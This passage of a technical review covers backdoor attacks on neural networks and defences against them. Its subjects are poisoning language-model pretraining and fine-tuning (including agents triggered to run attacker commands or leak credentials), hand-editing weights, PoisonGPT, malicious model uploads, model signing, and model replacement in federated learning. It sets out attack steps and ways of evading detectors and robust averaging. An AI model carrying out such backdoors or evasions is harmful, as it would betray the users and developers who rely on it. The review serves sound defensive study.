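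*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) offers a partial theory, with an exact solution for a single artificial neuron. In this model, a share π of the examples is poisoned, and the trigger's strength α is how far it shifts the input. If the neuron can use only fixed features of the input, the strength needed for a given success rate grows as π^(−1/2). If it can learn new features, as real networks do, the strength grows only as π^(−1/4). Cutting the share of poison by a factor of 100 then requires a trigger about 3 times as strong, compared with 10 times for fixed features. The theory covers only the share of poison, not the number of poisoned documents, and it still predicts that a smaller share needs a stronger trigger. Souly and colleagues kept the trigger the same within each experiment while the share changed, so the theory helps explain why a small share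 of poison can be enough but does not predict that the number of documents needed stays fixed.

It also predicts that the loss of accuracy on clean inputs shrinks with the square of π, so the loss is barely noticeable when π is small. Consistent with this, a backdoored Pythia scored within one percentage point of the original on eight standard benchmarks.

### How long the backdoor lasts

A developer may keep training a model on clean data after the last poisoned document. Souly and colleagues trained Pythia on five poisoned batches near the end of its pretraining and then on about a thousand clean ones. The backdoor's success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, and the backdoor still partly worked at the end. Just after the poisoning, the model had sometimes also switched to German on phrases that resembled the trigger. Clean training soon stopped this, which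 made the backdoor harder to discover by accident while it still worked.

In longer tests, the researchers trained the models on clean data for at least 1,700 steps. The backdoors had all worked almost perfectly at the start, but they faded at different speeds depending on how the researchers had mixed in the poison. The researchers had only three cases and found no clear pattern.

Fine-tuning weakened the backdoors more. When the poisoned examples came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the attack's success rate close to zero. The researchers also trained poisoned models to answer German questions in English, as a stand-in for safety training. This almost eliminated Pythia's backdoor, and about 100 such examples brought the attack's success rate on GPT-3.5-turbo below 30%. But the researchers already knew that the unwanted behaviour was writing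 in German. Ordinary safety training might work as well against a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers, since developers already train models to refuse those, but they would have no obvious corrective examples for a behaviour that nobody has thought of.

The researchers did not put their 13-billion-weight models through the full training of a commercial assistant, so their experiments do not show whether the gibberish backdoor would have survived it.

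### Harder behaviours need more poison

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) objects that producing gibberish is very different from stealing data, and that the largest model tested was much smaller than frontier systems. The objection is fair, and Souly and colleagues themselves list more complex behaviour as an open question. Later experiments suggest that more difficult behaviours require more poisoned documents.

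Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, pretrained models of up to 4 billion weights and turned them into agents that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text, roughly half a million short documents, to plant a backdoor that made the agent run a command of the attacker's choice. The later training, which they kept clean, consisted of imitating good examples, learning from preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks.

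The backdoor survived all three stages of clean training. When the trigger was an ordinary-looking type of file path, the largest model produced the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts, and in about half of all single attempts. When the trigger was a rare string, the figure for 32 attempts was only 10.5%. The first stage of clean training strengthened the file-path backdoor, from 30% of prompts to 92%, because before then the model had not learned the chat format used in the tests. A test straight after pretraining would therefore have underestimated the danger.

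With 250 documents, this backdoor never worked in any of the models they tried. With 2,500, the rare string worked on 1.4% of prompts in the one 4-billion-weight model they trained that way. Their documents averaged about 200 tokens, compared with 1,680 for Souly and colleagues, so 2,500 of them contain only slightly more text than the 250 that reliably produced gibberish. The harder behaviour therefore needed much more poison, even measured in tokens.

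These runs do not show whether a fixed number of documents is also enough for the harder behaviour. With 50,000 documents and the rare trigger, success was 0.6% in the smallest model, 20.8% in the middle one and 0.8% in the largest, with one run per model. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, success ranged from 3.8% to 20% across three runs of the largest model that differed only in random seed, so a single run is weak evidence.

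Fine-tuning experiments give clearer support. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-weight agent 161 times to send out the user's credentials once the date reached a chosen year. They varied the numbers of clean and poisoned examples separately, and found that the number of poisoned examples determined whether the backdoor took hold. It never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and commonly did with about 1,000 or more. They conclude that a bigger clean dataset gives no protection, but their clean data varied only fourfold, compared with a hundredfold in the Llama experiments. In one setting, four runs ended with almost identical training losses but backdoor success rates from 23% to 99.7%, so the loss could not have been used to tell which runs had produced a working backdoor.

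At the other extreme, *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports reliable backdoors in adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that developers train on top of an existing model. The backdoors took about 23 poisoned examples in a model with 1.5 billion weights and 15 in a model with 7 billion. The larger model needed fewer examples, and Hu and colleagues likewise found stronger backdoors in larger models.

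Graf and colleagues found the opposite for poison without a trigger. They planted one-sided claims about pairs of rival companies. After clean fine-tuning, about 40% of the effect remained in a model with 65 million weights, but less than 15% remained in one with 1.3 billion. All these models are far smaller than current commercial ones, and the conflicting trends make extrapolating from them risky.

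### Hashing the corpus and reading it

Suppose the developer of the 13-billion-weight model hashes the training text after collecting it and the weights after training, and has both hashes timestamped. Both hashes verify, because the text already contained the 250 documents and the weights already contained the backdoor when they were hashed. A web crawl also has no earlier, trusted version to compare the text with.

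The developer could try reading the text. Assume that it consists of 260 million documents, about 1,000 tokens each, and that reviewers read a random sample of 100,000. The chance that the sample contains at least one poisoned document is

1 − (1 − 250/260,000,000)^100,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−0.096) ≈ 0.09

Reviewing the sample of 100,000 documents at a minute each would take most of a year's full-time work and give a 9% chance of encountering at least one poisoned document. A 95% chance would require reviewing about 3.1 million documents, or almost 30 years of work. Reviewers would also have to recognise the poisoned document, and one page of gibberish does not stand out much in a web crawl. A suspicious pattern appears only when the same odd phrase turns up twice, and the chance that the sample contains two or more poisoned documents is about 0.4%.

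Software can scan every training document. Hu and colleagues argue that filters would need to catch nearly all the poison, but the requirement is lower for the gibberish backdoor. Because 100 documents were too few for that attack to work, a filter that removed 150 of the 250, or 60%, would probably defeat it. Some false alarms would be acceptable, since a developer loses little by discarding one clean document in a thousand without reviewing it. However, an attacker who expects a filter can plant more documents. If there were 2,500, the filter would have to catch 96%.

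Detection also depends on what the poison looks like. Software can spot gibberish more easily than documents like those Hu and colleagues planted, which read like ordinary technical notes. Having a language model rewrite the training text has the same weakness. When Graf and colleagues tried it, it removed gibberish poison but left about two thirds of the one-sided claims.

The hash of the training text becomes more useful if someone discovers the trigger later. Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored", because the attacker has to choose the poison first and the defender can inspect the data and the model afterwards. That advantage depends on the developer keeping the data unchanged. If they do, a simple text search for the trigger finds all 250 documents, and the timestamped hash proves that they were there on the date of the certificate and that nobody has deleted any since.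 The hash does not prove that the model was trained on this text. An investigator who has only a hash of the weights has no text to search. If the developer then removes the documents and retrains, the new model has a new hash, and the old certificate remains valid for the backdoored model.

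## Weights altered after training, and model signing

An attacker who can access a model's weights can edit the finished model without planting documents in its training data. This can happen on the developer's servers, on the site that distributes the model, or on a user's disk. Comparing hashes reveals the edit only if someone hashed the original weights beforehand.

### Backdoors built by hand

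Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), added backdoors to trained image classifiers by changing the weights directly, without further training. They needed only 50 to 250 images of the kind the network classifies, not the training data itself.

The method exploits spare capacity. Many of a network's units, or neurons, hardly affect its answers on ordinary images. The attacker finds them by setting each neuron's output to zero in turn and checking whether accuracy falls, and then proceeds as follows:

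1. Run the sample images through the network with and without the trigger, such as a small checkerboard in one corner, and pick the spare neurons whose outputs differ most between the two.
2. Strengthen the weights that feed those neurons until their outputs with and without the trigger overlap by less than 1%.
3. Adjust each neuron's bias, a constant added to its input, so that clean images produce an output of about zero.
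4. Strengthen the connections from those neurons to the class the attacker has chosen.

The third step protects the backdoor from later training. For a weight w on a connection leaving a neuron, the gradient is

∂L/∂w = a × δ

where L is the loss, a is the neuron's output and δ is an error signal from the next layer. If a is zero for every clean image, the gradient is zero too, and fine-tuning on clean images leaves w where the attacker put it.

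On four image datasets, the backdoors worked on at least 96% of triggered images and lowered accuracy by at most about three percentage points. Making one took a few minutes for simple networks and an hour for a complex one. Five rounds of fine-tuning on clean data reduced the success rate by up to about 11%, somewhat less than the 16% for backdoors made with poisoned data.

Hong and colleagues also tried to evade Neural Cleanse, a detector that searches for the smallest pattern of pixels that makes a network put nearly all images in one class. With triggers larger than 12 by 12 pixels, it flagged the backdoored networks at most 10% of the time. But they ran this test on 28-pixel-wide images of handwritten digits, where a 12-by-12 trigger covers almost a fifth of the image and is easy to see. An 8-by-8 trigger escaped detection completely when the attacker accepted a success rate of 93%.

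Hong and colleagues conclude that no tool will ever find every backdoor, just as none can find every piece of malicious code in a compiled program. They would rather have the supplier prove that training ran as agreed.

### PoisonGPT

In 2023, Huynh and Hardouin of Mithril Security, a French company, demonstrated a similar attack on a language model in *PoisonGPT*. They edited GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first person to land on the Moon but otherwise behaved normally.

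They used an editing method called ROME, which treats one weight matrix W inside the network as a lookup table. A vector k represents the subject of a fact, and the product Wk is what the network retrieves about it. To make the network retrieve a different answer v, ROME replaces W with

W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v. The matrix C summarises the inputs that W normally receives, and including it keeps the change small for other subjects. Standard benchmarks did not reveal the edit, since detecting it would require a question about the Moon landing.

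Huynh and Hardouin then uploaded the model to Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, under the name "EleuterAI", without the h. According to the AI Incident Database, the page warned that this was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research only. Comparing the model's hash with one published by EleutherAI would have exposed the substitution, but a hash taken from the fake page would have matched.

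### Malicious models since then

Criminals have copied the lookalike names, but in the cases reported in 2026 they put the malicious part in the files around the weights.

In May, someone copied the page of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model almost word for word and told visitors to run an accompanying script. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that a function in the script, named as if it verified a checksum, switched off a security check and fetched a program that stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. The page showed about 244,000 downloads within 18 hours, but HiddenLayer says that number was almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked the page, 657 had names that followed one of two machine-made patterns.

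In the autumn, the security company Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories posing as small test versions of Qwen2, an open Chinese model. Antipov (2026) writes in the Russian news report *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму* that the most popular one contained no model, only a script that installed a cryptocurrency miner. That repository had 28,412 downloads by 28 October. The script ran if the user had allowed code from the repository to run, and Hugging Face's automatic scanners missed it. In November, the security company JFrog found a password stealer posing as a Llama model, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026).

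Another November case came closer to tampering with a model. People who run language models on their own computers usually download them as GGUF files, which contain the weights and a chat template, a small program that formats the conversation as input for the model. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face, which found five malicious GGUF models with 2,428 downloads between them. One uploader had added a Windows remote-control program to the end of two files, after the weights, in a part that model-loading software does not read. Days later the uploader rewrote the templates so that the models would begin each answer with a command for the user to run, which extracted and started the hidden program.

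None of these cases involved edited weights, but that is only weak evidence that nobody uploads them, because Düzgün's tool looks for suspicious templates and stray bytes and would not have flagged PoisonGPT. Still, someone trying to steal passwords has little reason to do anything as delicate as editing weights.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed that an attacker can substitute a model without using a lookalike name, by re-registering the name of a deleted Hugging Face account and recreating its models' old addresses. Any program that fetches one of those models by name alone then receives the attacker's version.

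### How model signing works

Google, NVIDIA and HiddenLayer worked through the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, to develop a tool for signing models. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny et al., 2025) announced the first stable version in April 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens et al., 2025) set out the file format two months later.

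A developer can sign with an ordinary private key, but the project recommends Sigstore, a public signing service that removes the need to store one. Signing then works like this:

1. The signing program hashes every file that belongs to the model, including the weights, the settings and the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens). It writes the names and hashes into a list, the manifest.
2. It creates a new pair of keys in memory. The developer, or the automated training job, logs in through a provider such as Google or GitHub.
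3. Sigstore issues a certificate that ties the public key to that identity. The certificate is valid only briefly, long enough to sign one model.
4. The program signs the manifest with the private key, which never reaches the disk.
5. It sends the signature and certificate to a public log, which adds a signed timestamp. The log accepts new entries but no changes to old ones.
6. The developer publishes the signature file next to the model.

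To check the model, a user hashes the files again, compares the hashes with those in the manifest, and verifies the manifest's signature. The user also checks that the certificate names the right identity and that the log entry was made while the certificate was valid. The check still works years after the certificate has expired.

The signature covers the whole manifest, so changing even one file makes the check fail. If the November attacker had added the new template to someone else's signed GGUF model, the check would have detected the change. But the attacker owned the account and could have signed the new version too.

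Checking the signer's identity therefore matters as much as checking the hashes. IBM signs its Granite language models and tells users to confirm that the signer was granite.preview@ibm.com. A user who accepted any valid signature would accept one from "EleuterAI". When a model comes from an unknown uploader, the user may have no trusted identity to check the signature against.

Sigstore's *Security model* describes a log entry as evidence that data existed before a certain time, which is also what an ordinary timestamp shows. The log is also meant to make misuse visible. If an employee secretly signs a corrupt model in the company's name, the signature appears in the public log, where the company can find it. Sigstore does not monitor the logs for such misuse itself, and warns that misbehaviour by its own services might go unnoticed if no outsider watches them.

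A developer can sign two versions of a model and give them to different people, and both will pass verification. The log only makes both signatures public, so that someone comparing them could notice. Google's announcement of the tool is therefore too strong when it says the log makes it impossible to show different users different versions of a model.

A signature also doesn't show whether the signer's login was stolen. When a software registry signs whatever its users upload, a release pushed with a stolen token gets the same signature as a genuine one (Nesbitt, 2026, *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries*). Sigstore's short-lived certificates are meant to limit the damage from such a theft. Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* describes a flaw that defeated this protection by turning one stolen login token into permanent signing access.

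### Who signs, and when

NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. IBM still calls the signatures on its Granite models experimental. OpenSSF worked with Kaggle, Google's site for sharing datasets and models, on a prototype that signs models automatically when their makers upload them.

Maruseac and colleagues recommend signing during training and checking the signature at every later use. NVIDIA signs just before publication, after it has trained, optimised and packaged the model, and the Kaggle prototype signs at upload. If someone edited the weights after training but before signing, the edited version would get a valid signature. Hong and colleagues needed at most an hour to handcraft a backdoor, so even a short gap between training and signing is long enough for such an attack.

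NVIDIA's catalogue includes a signed 131-gigabyte version of Llama 3.1, which Meta trained. NVIDIA's signature shows that users have the file NVIDIA published. They would need a signature or hash from Meta to check whether it is also the file Meta released.

NVIDIA's instructions also have users download the model, its signature and the certificate used to check the signature from NVIDIA's own servers. An attacker who took over those servers could replace all three, so a careful user would keep an earlier copy of the certificate or get it from another source. In July 2026 Hugging Face, which also distributes models, confirmed that it had suffered a cyberattack powered by an AI agent (Fadilpašić, 2026, *'This one was different from anything we had handled before'*).

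### The cost of hashing large models

Checking a model before every use means hashing every byte of it each time. Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, measured up to 26 seconds for GPT2-XL, a 2019 language model with about 1.6 billion weights. If each weight takes up four bytes, the file is about 6.4 gigabytes, and the 131-gigabyte Llama would take about nine minutes at the same speed. That delay is tolerable once, after a download, but a company that starts many copies a day may be tempted to skip the check.

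An ordinary hash function is slow on large files because each step needs the result of the one before. Sentry, the system that Gan and Ghodsi propose, uses a hash tree instead. It divides the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes, hashes each block separately, and then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single hash remains. Thousands of these calculations can run at once on a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that also runs the model. Sentry can therefore check the weights once they are in the GPU's memory, which also catches changes made on the user's disk.

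The fastest version of the tree was 11 to 269 times as fast as the ordinary method, depending on the model and hash function. The gain was smaller for SHA-256, because modern processors have special instructions for it. The comparison slightly overstates the GPU's advantage, because the ordinary method hashed one block after another on a 64-core processor, and a tree would have let those cores share the work. Gan and Ghodsi's GPU had 48 gigabytes of memory, so their tests do not cover a model the size of the 131-gigabyte Llama.

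Sentry can also check training data during training, when the program shuffles the examples. It hashes each example and adds up the hashes:

D = h(x₁) + h(x₂) + … + h(xₙ) mod q

Here h(xᵢ) is the hash of example i, and q is a fixed number that limits the size of the sum. The order of the examples does not affect D, so the program can compare D with the value that the data's supplier signed. But D is complete only after every example has passed through, when the network has already trained on any altered ones and the developer has to discard that work.

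### Quantised and fine-tuned copies

Few people run a large model exactly as its developer released it. To fit it on a smaller machine, they often quantise it, which means storing each weight with fewer bits. In a simple version, the program divides each weight w by a scale s and stores the nearest whole number, round(w/s). Reducing 16 bits per weight to 4 shrinks the file to about a quarter of its size, and the copy answers almost as well as the original.

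A quantised copy of a model has a different hash from the original, so the developer's signature fails on a legitimate copy just as it fails on one with a backdoor. Whoever made the copy therefore has to sign it, and users have to trust that person as well as the developer. If the conversion gives the same result every time, a user with the signed original can repeat it and compare hashes, but this requires a machine that can handle the original.

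Fine-tuning changes the weights too, and repeating it requires the data and the settings. Sentry helps partly by hashing each layer of the network separately. If a company fine-tunes only the last few layers, the hashes of the others should still match the original's. A verifier can then see which layers changed, but not whether the changes are harmless, and an attacker can put a backdoor in the layers that were supposed to change.

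Google wants developers to check a model's signature both before they use the model and before they build on it. The model they build then needs its own signature, which will also cover any backdoor in the original that survives fine-tuning.

### Checking a model without a signature file

Many customers cannot hash a model's weights because they never receive the file. They rent a server that runs the model or pay for access through an API, an interface that accepts inputs and returns outputs. *Sensitive-Sample Fingerprinting of Deep Neural Networks* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2019) introduces a check for a customer who has the original model and wants to know whether a cloud provider is still running it unchanged.

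The customer first looks for inputs whose outputs depend strongly on the weights. If f(W, x) is the output of a model with weights W on input x, the customer searches for an x that makes

‖∂f(W, x)/∂W‖²

as large as possible while still looking like a normal image. If someone later changes the weights by a small amount Δ, the output changes by roughly ∂f/∂W times Δ, and for such an input even a small edit should be visible. The customer records the original's answers to a few of these inputs, sends the same inputs to the provider from time to time and compares.

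He and colleagues reported that this detected over 99.95% of the altered models in their tests, with no false alarms. Ordinary test images are much less sensitive, so the customer would need many more of them. The tests involved image classifiers, which give the same answer to the same picture every time. A chatbot that chooses its words partly at random would be harder to check this way. The inputs must also stay secret, because a dishonest provider who recognised them could use the original model to answer only those inputs.

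A fragile watermark is a mark hidden in the weights that is disturbed when they are edited, so it suits a verifier who has the weights but no separate signature. *DeepiSign-G* (Abuadbba et al., 2024) embeds one using the Walsh–Hadamard transform, which turns a block of weights into an equal number of sums, each adding some of the weights and subtracting the rest. The method stores the mark in a few of these sums and then converts the sums back into weights, which changes the weights too little to affect accuracy noticeably. Since every sum depends on every weight in the block, editing one weight disturbs the mark. In the paper's experiments, this detected nearly all tampering.

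Both methods compare a model with an earlier state, and somebody has to know that the earlier state was clean. If Huynh and Hardouin had watermarked PoisonGPT after editing it, the watermark would have been intact on every copy. A customer who recorded the edited model's answers as a fingerprint would have found the same answers at every later check.

### When the signer's own systems are compromised

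Google's announcement says that signing lets every user trust a model, assuming the training infrastructure is "trustworthy and not compromised". Gan and Ghodsi also assume that the model's signer is secure. But a signer can be compromised, as happened in an attack on the software company SolarWinds.

Thousands of companies and government agencies used SolarWinds' Orion program to manage their networks. By early 2020, attackers had broken into the system that SolarWinds used to compile Orion. They installed a program that waited for a compilation to start, replaced one source file with a version containing a backdoor, and put the original back afterwards. SolarWinds then signed the update with its own key and sent it out. Up to 18,000 customers installed it. The signature was genuine and the file had not changed since it was signed, so checking either would not have warned customers.

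Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing is for the bad days*, writes that a recorded hash cannot show whether the bytes "were ever the right bytes", and that signing tools exist to address this problem. A signature provides only partial evidence, because it shows who approved the bytes. SolarWinds, for example, signed software updates that contained malicious code.

Google's promise also doesn't follow from its assumption. If the training text contains Souly and colleagues' 250 poisoned documents, users receive a validly signed model with a backdoor, even if nobody has broken into the developer's servers.

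The attackers left SolarWinds' stored source code clean, so an independent team that compiled it on another machine would have produced a program without the backdoor and could have noticed the difference. Similarly, repeating a model's training could expose a backdoor that an attacker had added to the weights by hand, if the training gave the same result each time. Hong and colleagues warn that the results often vary because GPUs introduce small random differences. Even a perfect repetition would only reproduce a backdoor learned from the 250 documents, as would the reruns that Berghoff proposes.

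## Backdoored updates in federated learning

An attacker needs access to the developer's files to edit a finished model, but can tamper with a federated learning model just by taking part in its training, because the developer asks outsiders to work on the weights. Developers use federated learning to protect users' privacy. For example, a company can improve a phone keyboard's word suggestions by training the model on people's phones instead of collecting their messages. By 2021, Google used federated learning for its Gboard keyboard, Apple for speech recognition in Siri and WeBank for predicting credit risk, according to *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021).

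Training proceeds in rounds:

1. The server picks some participants at random and sends them the shared model.
2. Each participant trains a copy on its own data and sends back an update, which is the difference between its copy and the shared model.
3. The server averages the updates and adds the result to the shared model.

Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, write the last step as

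G′ = G + (η/n) × [(L₁ − G) + (L₂ − G) + … + (Lₘ − G)]

Here G is the shared model, Lᵢ is participant i's copy, m is the number of participants in the round, n is the number in the whole system, and η is the server's learning rate.

### Replacing the shared model in one round

In their image experiments n was 100 and η was 1, so the server added one hundredth of each update. Suppose an attacker has trained a backdoored model X, in which a certain weight is 0.5, and that weight is 0.3 in the shared model. An ordinary update of 0.2 would move the shared weight only to 0.302, and the other participants would soon undo the change. But nothing forces the attacker to send the true difference. If the attacker multiplies it by 100, the result is

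G′ = G + (1/100) × 100 × (X − G) + (1/100) × (sum of honest updates) ≈ X

The shared weight is now 0.5, and every other weight changes in the same way. The honest updates have little effect late in training because they point in different directions and mostly cancel out. Early in training they are larger and more alike, so a backdoor planted then fades quickly.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues used model replacement to make a classifier label certain cars, such as green cars or cars with racing stripes, as birds. The trigger was an ordinary feature of the car, so nobody had to alter the picture to activate the backdoor. After one attacker took part in one round, the backdoor worked almost every time, then gradually weakened. Accuracy on other pictures did not suffer. Model replacement scales up the attacker's update. Without this scaling, training on the same poisoned pictures did not install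 the backdoor in one round.

They also trained a word-prediction model on the posts of 83,293 Reddit users. An attacker who controlled about eight of those users could make the model complete a chosen sentence with a chosen word half the time. With poisoned data alone, the attacker would have needed to control 400 users according to the paper's introduction, or about 2,000 according to its results section.

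The paper presented model poisoning as a new class of attack. In *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018) used the same term for a similar attack, in which one of ten participants multiplied its update by ten. The shared model then confidently classified one particular picture of a sandal as a sneaker. This attack had no trigger, and the attacker had to take part in every round to maintain the effect.

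### Limiting the size of updates

A server can blunt model replacement by limiting the size of each update. The size, or norm, of an update u is

‖u‖ = √(u₁² + u₂² + u₃² + …)

where u₁, u₂ and so on are the changes to individual weights. If the size exceeds a limit B, the server multiplies the whole update by B/‖u‖. Suppose that X − G has size 1 and that B is 1.5. The attacker's scaled-up update has size 100, so the server shrinks it to 1.5 and then adds one hundredth of it. The shared model moves only 1.5% of the way to X. Getting there would take at least 67 rounds, even if the honest participants never pulled the model back.

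In *BackFed*, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested a limit on update size using CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The limit cut the success rate of a single-round attack from 99.4% to zero. When attackers instead sent unscaled updates whenever the server selected them over 300 rounds, the limit cut their success rate only from 58.2% to 48.9%.

A patient attacker's success depends largely on what the backdoor targets, as Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021) found in *RoFL*. They placed one attacker among the 30 or 40 participants in every round and limited updates to 1.5 times the median size. Attempts to have ordinary sevens read as ones, or green cars as birds, stayed below 10% success. An attack on European-style sevens, which were rare in the data, reached 50% success after 75 rounds. An attack meant to have photographs of Southwest Airlines planes classified as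 trucks took 500 rounds to reach the same rate.

Few honest participants have such pictures, so their updates do little to correct the mistake. The rare trigger phrase in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents probably survived clean training for the same reason. An attacker can also make common pictures rare by adding a pattern of pixels to them. This raised the success rate for sevens by more than 85 percentage points.

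### Robust averaging

Other defences replace the plain average with a rule that gives outliers less influence. For each weight, the trimmed mean drops the f largest and f smallest proposed changes, where f is the assumed number of attackers, and averages the rest. Krum instead picks a single update. For each of the k updates in a round, it adds up the distances to the k − f − 2 nearest others, then keeps the update with the lowest total.

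Both rules miss an attacker who stays close to the honest participants. Krum even saves the attacker the trouble of scaling, since it adopts the chosen update whole. Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hammer and Anvil*, let the attacker mix the malicious update with the average honest one:

u = α × malicious update + (1 − α) × average honest update

The attacker then searches for the largest α at which Krum still picks u. With one attacker among 20 participants, the backdoor worked on 97.3% of triggered pictures. This test was deliberately extreme, because the attacker knew the rule and saw every honest update before sending its own. Dao and colleagues' attackers did not know the rule, and Krum cut their success over 300 rounds from 58.2% to 5.1%, but under the trimmed mean it rose to 82.6%.

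Robust rules also penalise honest people whose unusual data makes their updates look like outliers. In Shejwalkar and colleagues' comparison, a CIFAR-10 model reached 86.6% accuracy with plain averaging and 46.9% with Krum. A variant that averages several updates chosen by Krum reached 86.2%, avoiding nearly all of that loss. For word prediction, Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that taking the median of each weight lowered accuracy from 19.3% to 16.2% without any attack.

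### Signatures and hidden updates

If participants sign their updates, the server can check who sent each one and that nobody changed it in transit. This keeps out impostors, but the attacker in model replacement is a genuine participant with a valid key. The update is already malicious when the attacker signs it. The server then sends out the backdoored model, and every honest participant starts the next round from it. If the server signs and timestamps that model, the signature and timestamp will also verify.

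Signatures can stop one participant from submitting several updates in a round. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) suggests group signatures, which prove membership of a group without naming the member but can still reveal that two submissions came from the same member. Ordinary signatures could also help after an attack, because a server that had kept every signed update could look for the one that introduced the backdoor and recompute the round without it.

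Many federated learning systems are designed so that the server cannot inspect individual updates. An update can reveal a lot about the data behind it, so participants hide their updates with secure aggregation. In a simple version, two phones agree on a random number r. One sends its update plus r, the other sends its update minus r, and r cancels out when the server adds the two. If every pair of phones does this, each message looks random but the total is correct. The server cannot see that one update is 100 times too large, or find out who sent it. It also cannot apply Krum or the trimmed mean, which need the individual updates. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) states that secure aggregation protects confidentiality but does nothing to stop malicious updates.

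A dishonest server is a separate problem, since it could replace updates or invent participants. In *zkFL* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), the server proves in each round that it combined the updates correctly, but a correctly computed total can still include a malicious update.

### Proving that a hidden update is small

A size limit can work with secure aggregation if participants prove that their hidden updates respect it. They use zero-knowledge proofs, which reveal nothing beyond the truth of the statement. Lycklama and colleagues' system works roughly like this:

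1. For each number w in the update, the participant sends a commitment, gʷhʳ, where g and h are public and r is random. It hides w but prevents the participant from changing it later.
2. The participant also commits to w² and proves that the two commitments match.
3. The participant proves that every w is small. The arithmetic wraps around at a large number q, like a clock, so a cheat could otherwise pick an enormous w that made the sum of squares look small.
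4. The participant proves that the sum of squares is below B².
5. The server checks the proofs and multiplies the commitments together. Because gᵃhʳ × gᵇhˢ = gᵃ⁺ᵇhʳ⁺ˢ, the product is a commitment to the sum of the updates. The server can read that sum once it has the total of the random numbers, without learning any single update.

The proofs take a lot of computing. Even for a simpler limit that applies to each number separately, proving that an update of 8,192 numbers stayed within the limit took 5.5 seconds on a rented server with 16 virtual processors. At that speed, the proof for an update to a language model with a billion weights would take nearly eight days. The models in the full tests had 19,000 to 818,000 weights.

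With the simpler limit, the server can reduce the work of proving by waiting for the commitments and then demanding proofs for only a random sample of the numbers. *Secure and Verifiable Data Collaboration with Low-Cost Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2023) also reduces this work by accepting a small risk of error, and calculates an upper bound on the probability that an update c times the permitted size gets through. *Armadillo* (2025) deals with participants who try to ruin a round by sending malformed messages.

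Even a perfect proof shows only that the update is within the size limit. The attacker who used European-style sevens stayed within that limit in every round and could have supplied a valid proof each time.

The proof also has to cover the actual change to the model's weights. Participants who fine-tune a large language model together often send adapters made of two small matrices, whose product is that change. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Low Rank Comes with Low Security* that servers check the two matrices separately and never their product, so two harmless-looking matrices can combine into a malicious update.

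### How serious the threat is in practice

Shejwalkar and colleagues, from the University of Massachusetts and Google, argue that researchers have exaggerated the danger. Many papers assumed that the attacker controls 20% to 50% of participants. Gboard has about a billion installations, so 25% would be 250 million phones. Buying phones would cost about $25 each, and anyone who could secretly run code on that many phones could make more money by stealing bank logins. They consider 0.1% of participants a realistic maximum for attackers who only poison data on the phones, and 0.01% for those who tamper with the updates directly.

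They then tested attacks meant to lower the model's overall accuracy. With a robust rule or a size limit, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in most settings, even when 1% of participants were compromised. The simple size limit did as well as more elaborate rules.

Their claim that plain averaging is also "highly robust" is weaker. With 0.01% of participants tampering with updates, accuracy on handwritten characters fell from 83.4% to 73.4%, yet they call a smaller fall, from 85% to between 78% and 82%, significant for a commercial service. They also report that plain averaging was the only rule used in practice at the time.

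These experiments did not include backdoors. Bagdasaryan and colleagues' eight Reddit users were 0.01% of the total, the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic, and that was enough to plant a backdoor when the server used plain averaging. For an app with millions of users, limiting the size of updates probably removes most of the danger. If 0.01% of phones are compromised and each round uses 50, a compromised phone takes part in about one round in 200. The attack on the airline photographs needed an attacker in 500 rounds, which would take about 100,000 rounds at that rate. Common models finish training in fewer than 10,000 rounds, and honest updates could weaken the backdoor during the long gaps between malicious ones.

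The case is less clear for 20 hospitals or banks that train a model together. All take part in every round, so one compromised member is 5% of the participants each time. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider such attacks unlikely because the members have contracts with each other and professionally maintained software. That argument is about how often members will be compromised, so it offers little reassurance once a member has been compromised.

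### Attacks and defences in 2025 and 2026

Fenaux and colleagues ran experiments that resemble the hospital case, with 20 participants, up to eight of them malicious. A size limit alone failed against one attacker, whose attack succeeded 90.5% of the time. They then combined two kinds of defence. The server first filters out updates that differ too much from the rest, which forces the attacker to make small changes. It then fine-tunes the shared model on a few clean examples, which erases small changes more easily than large ones.

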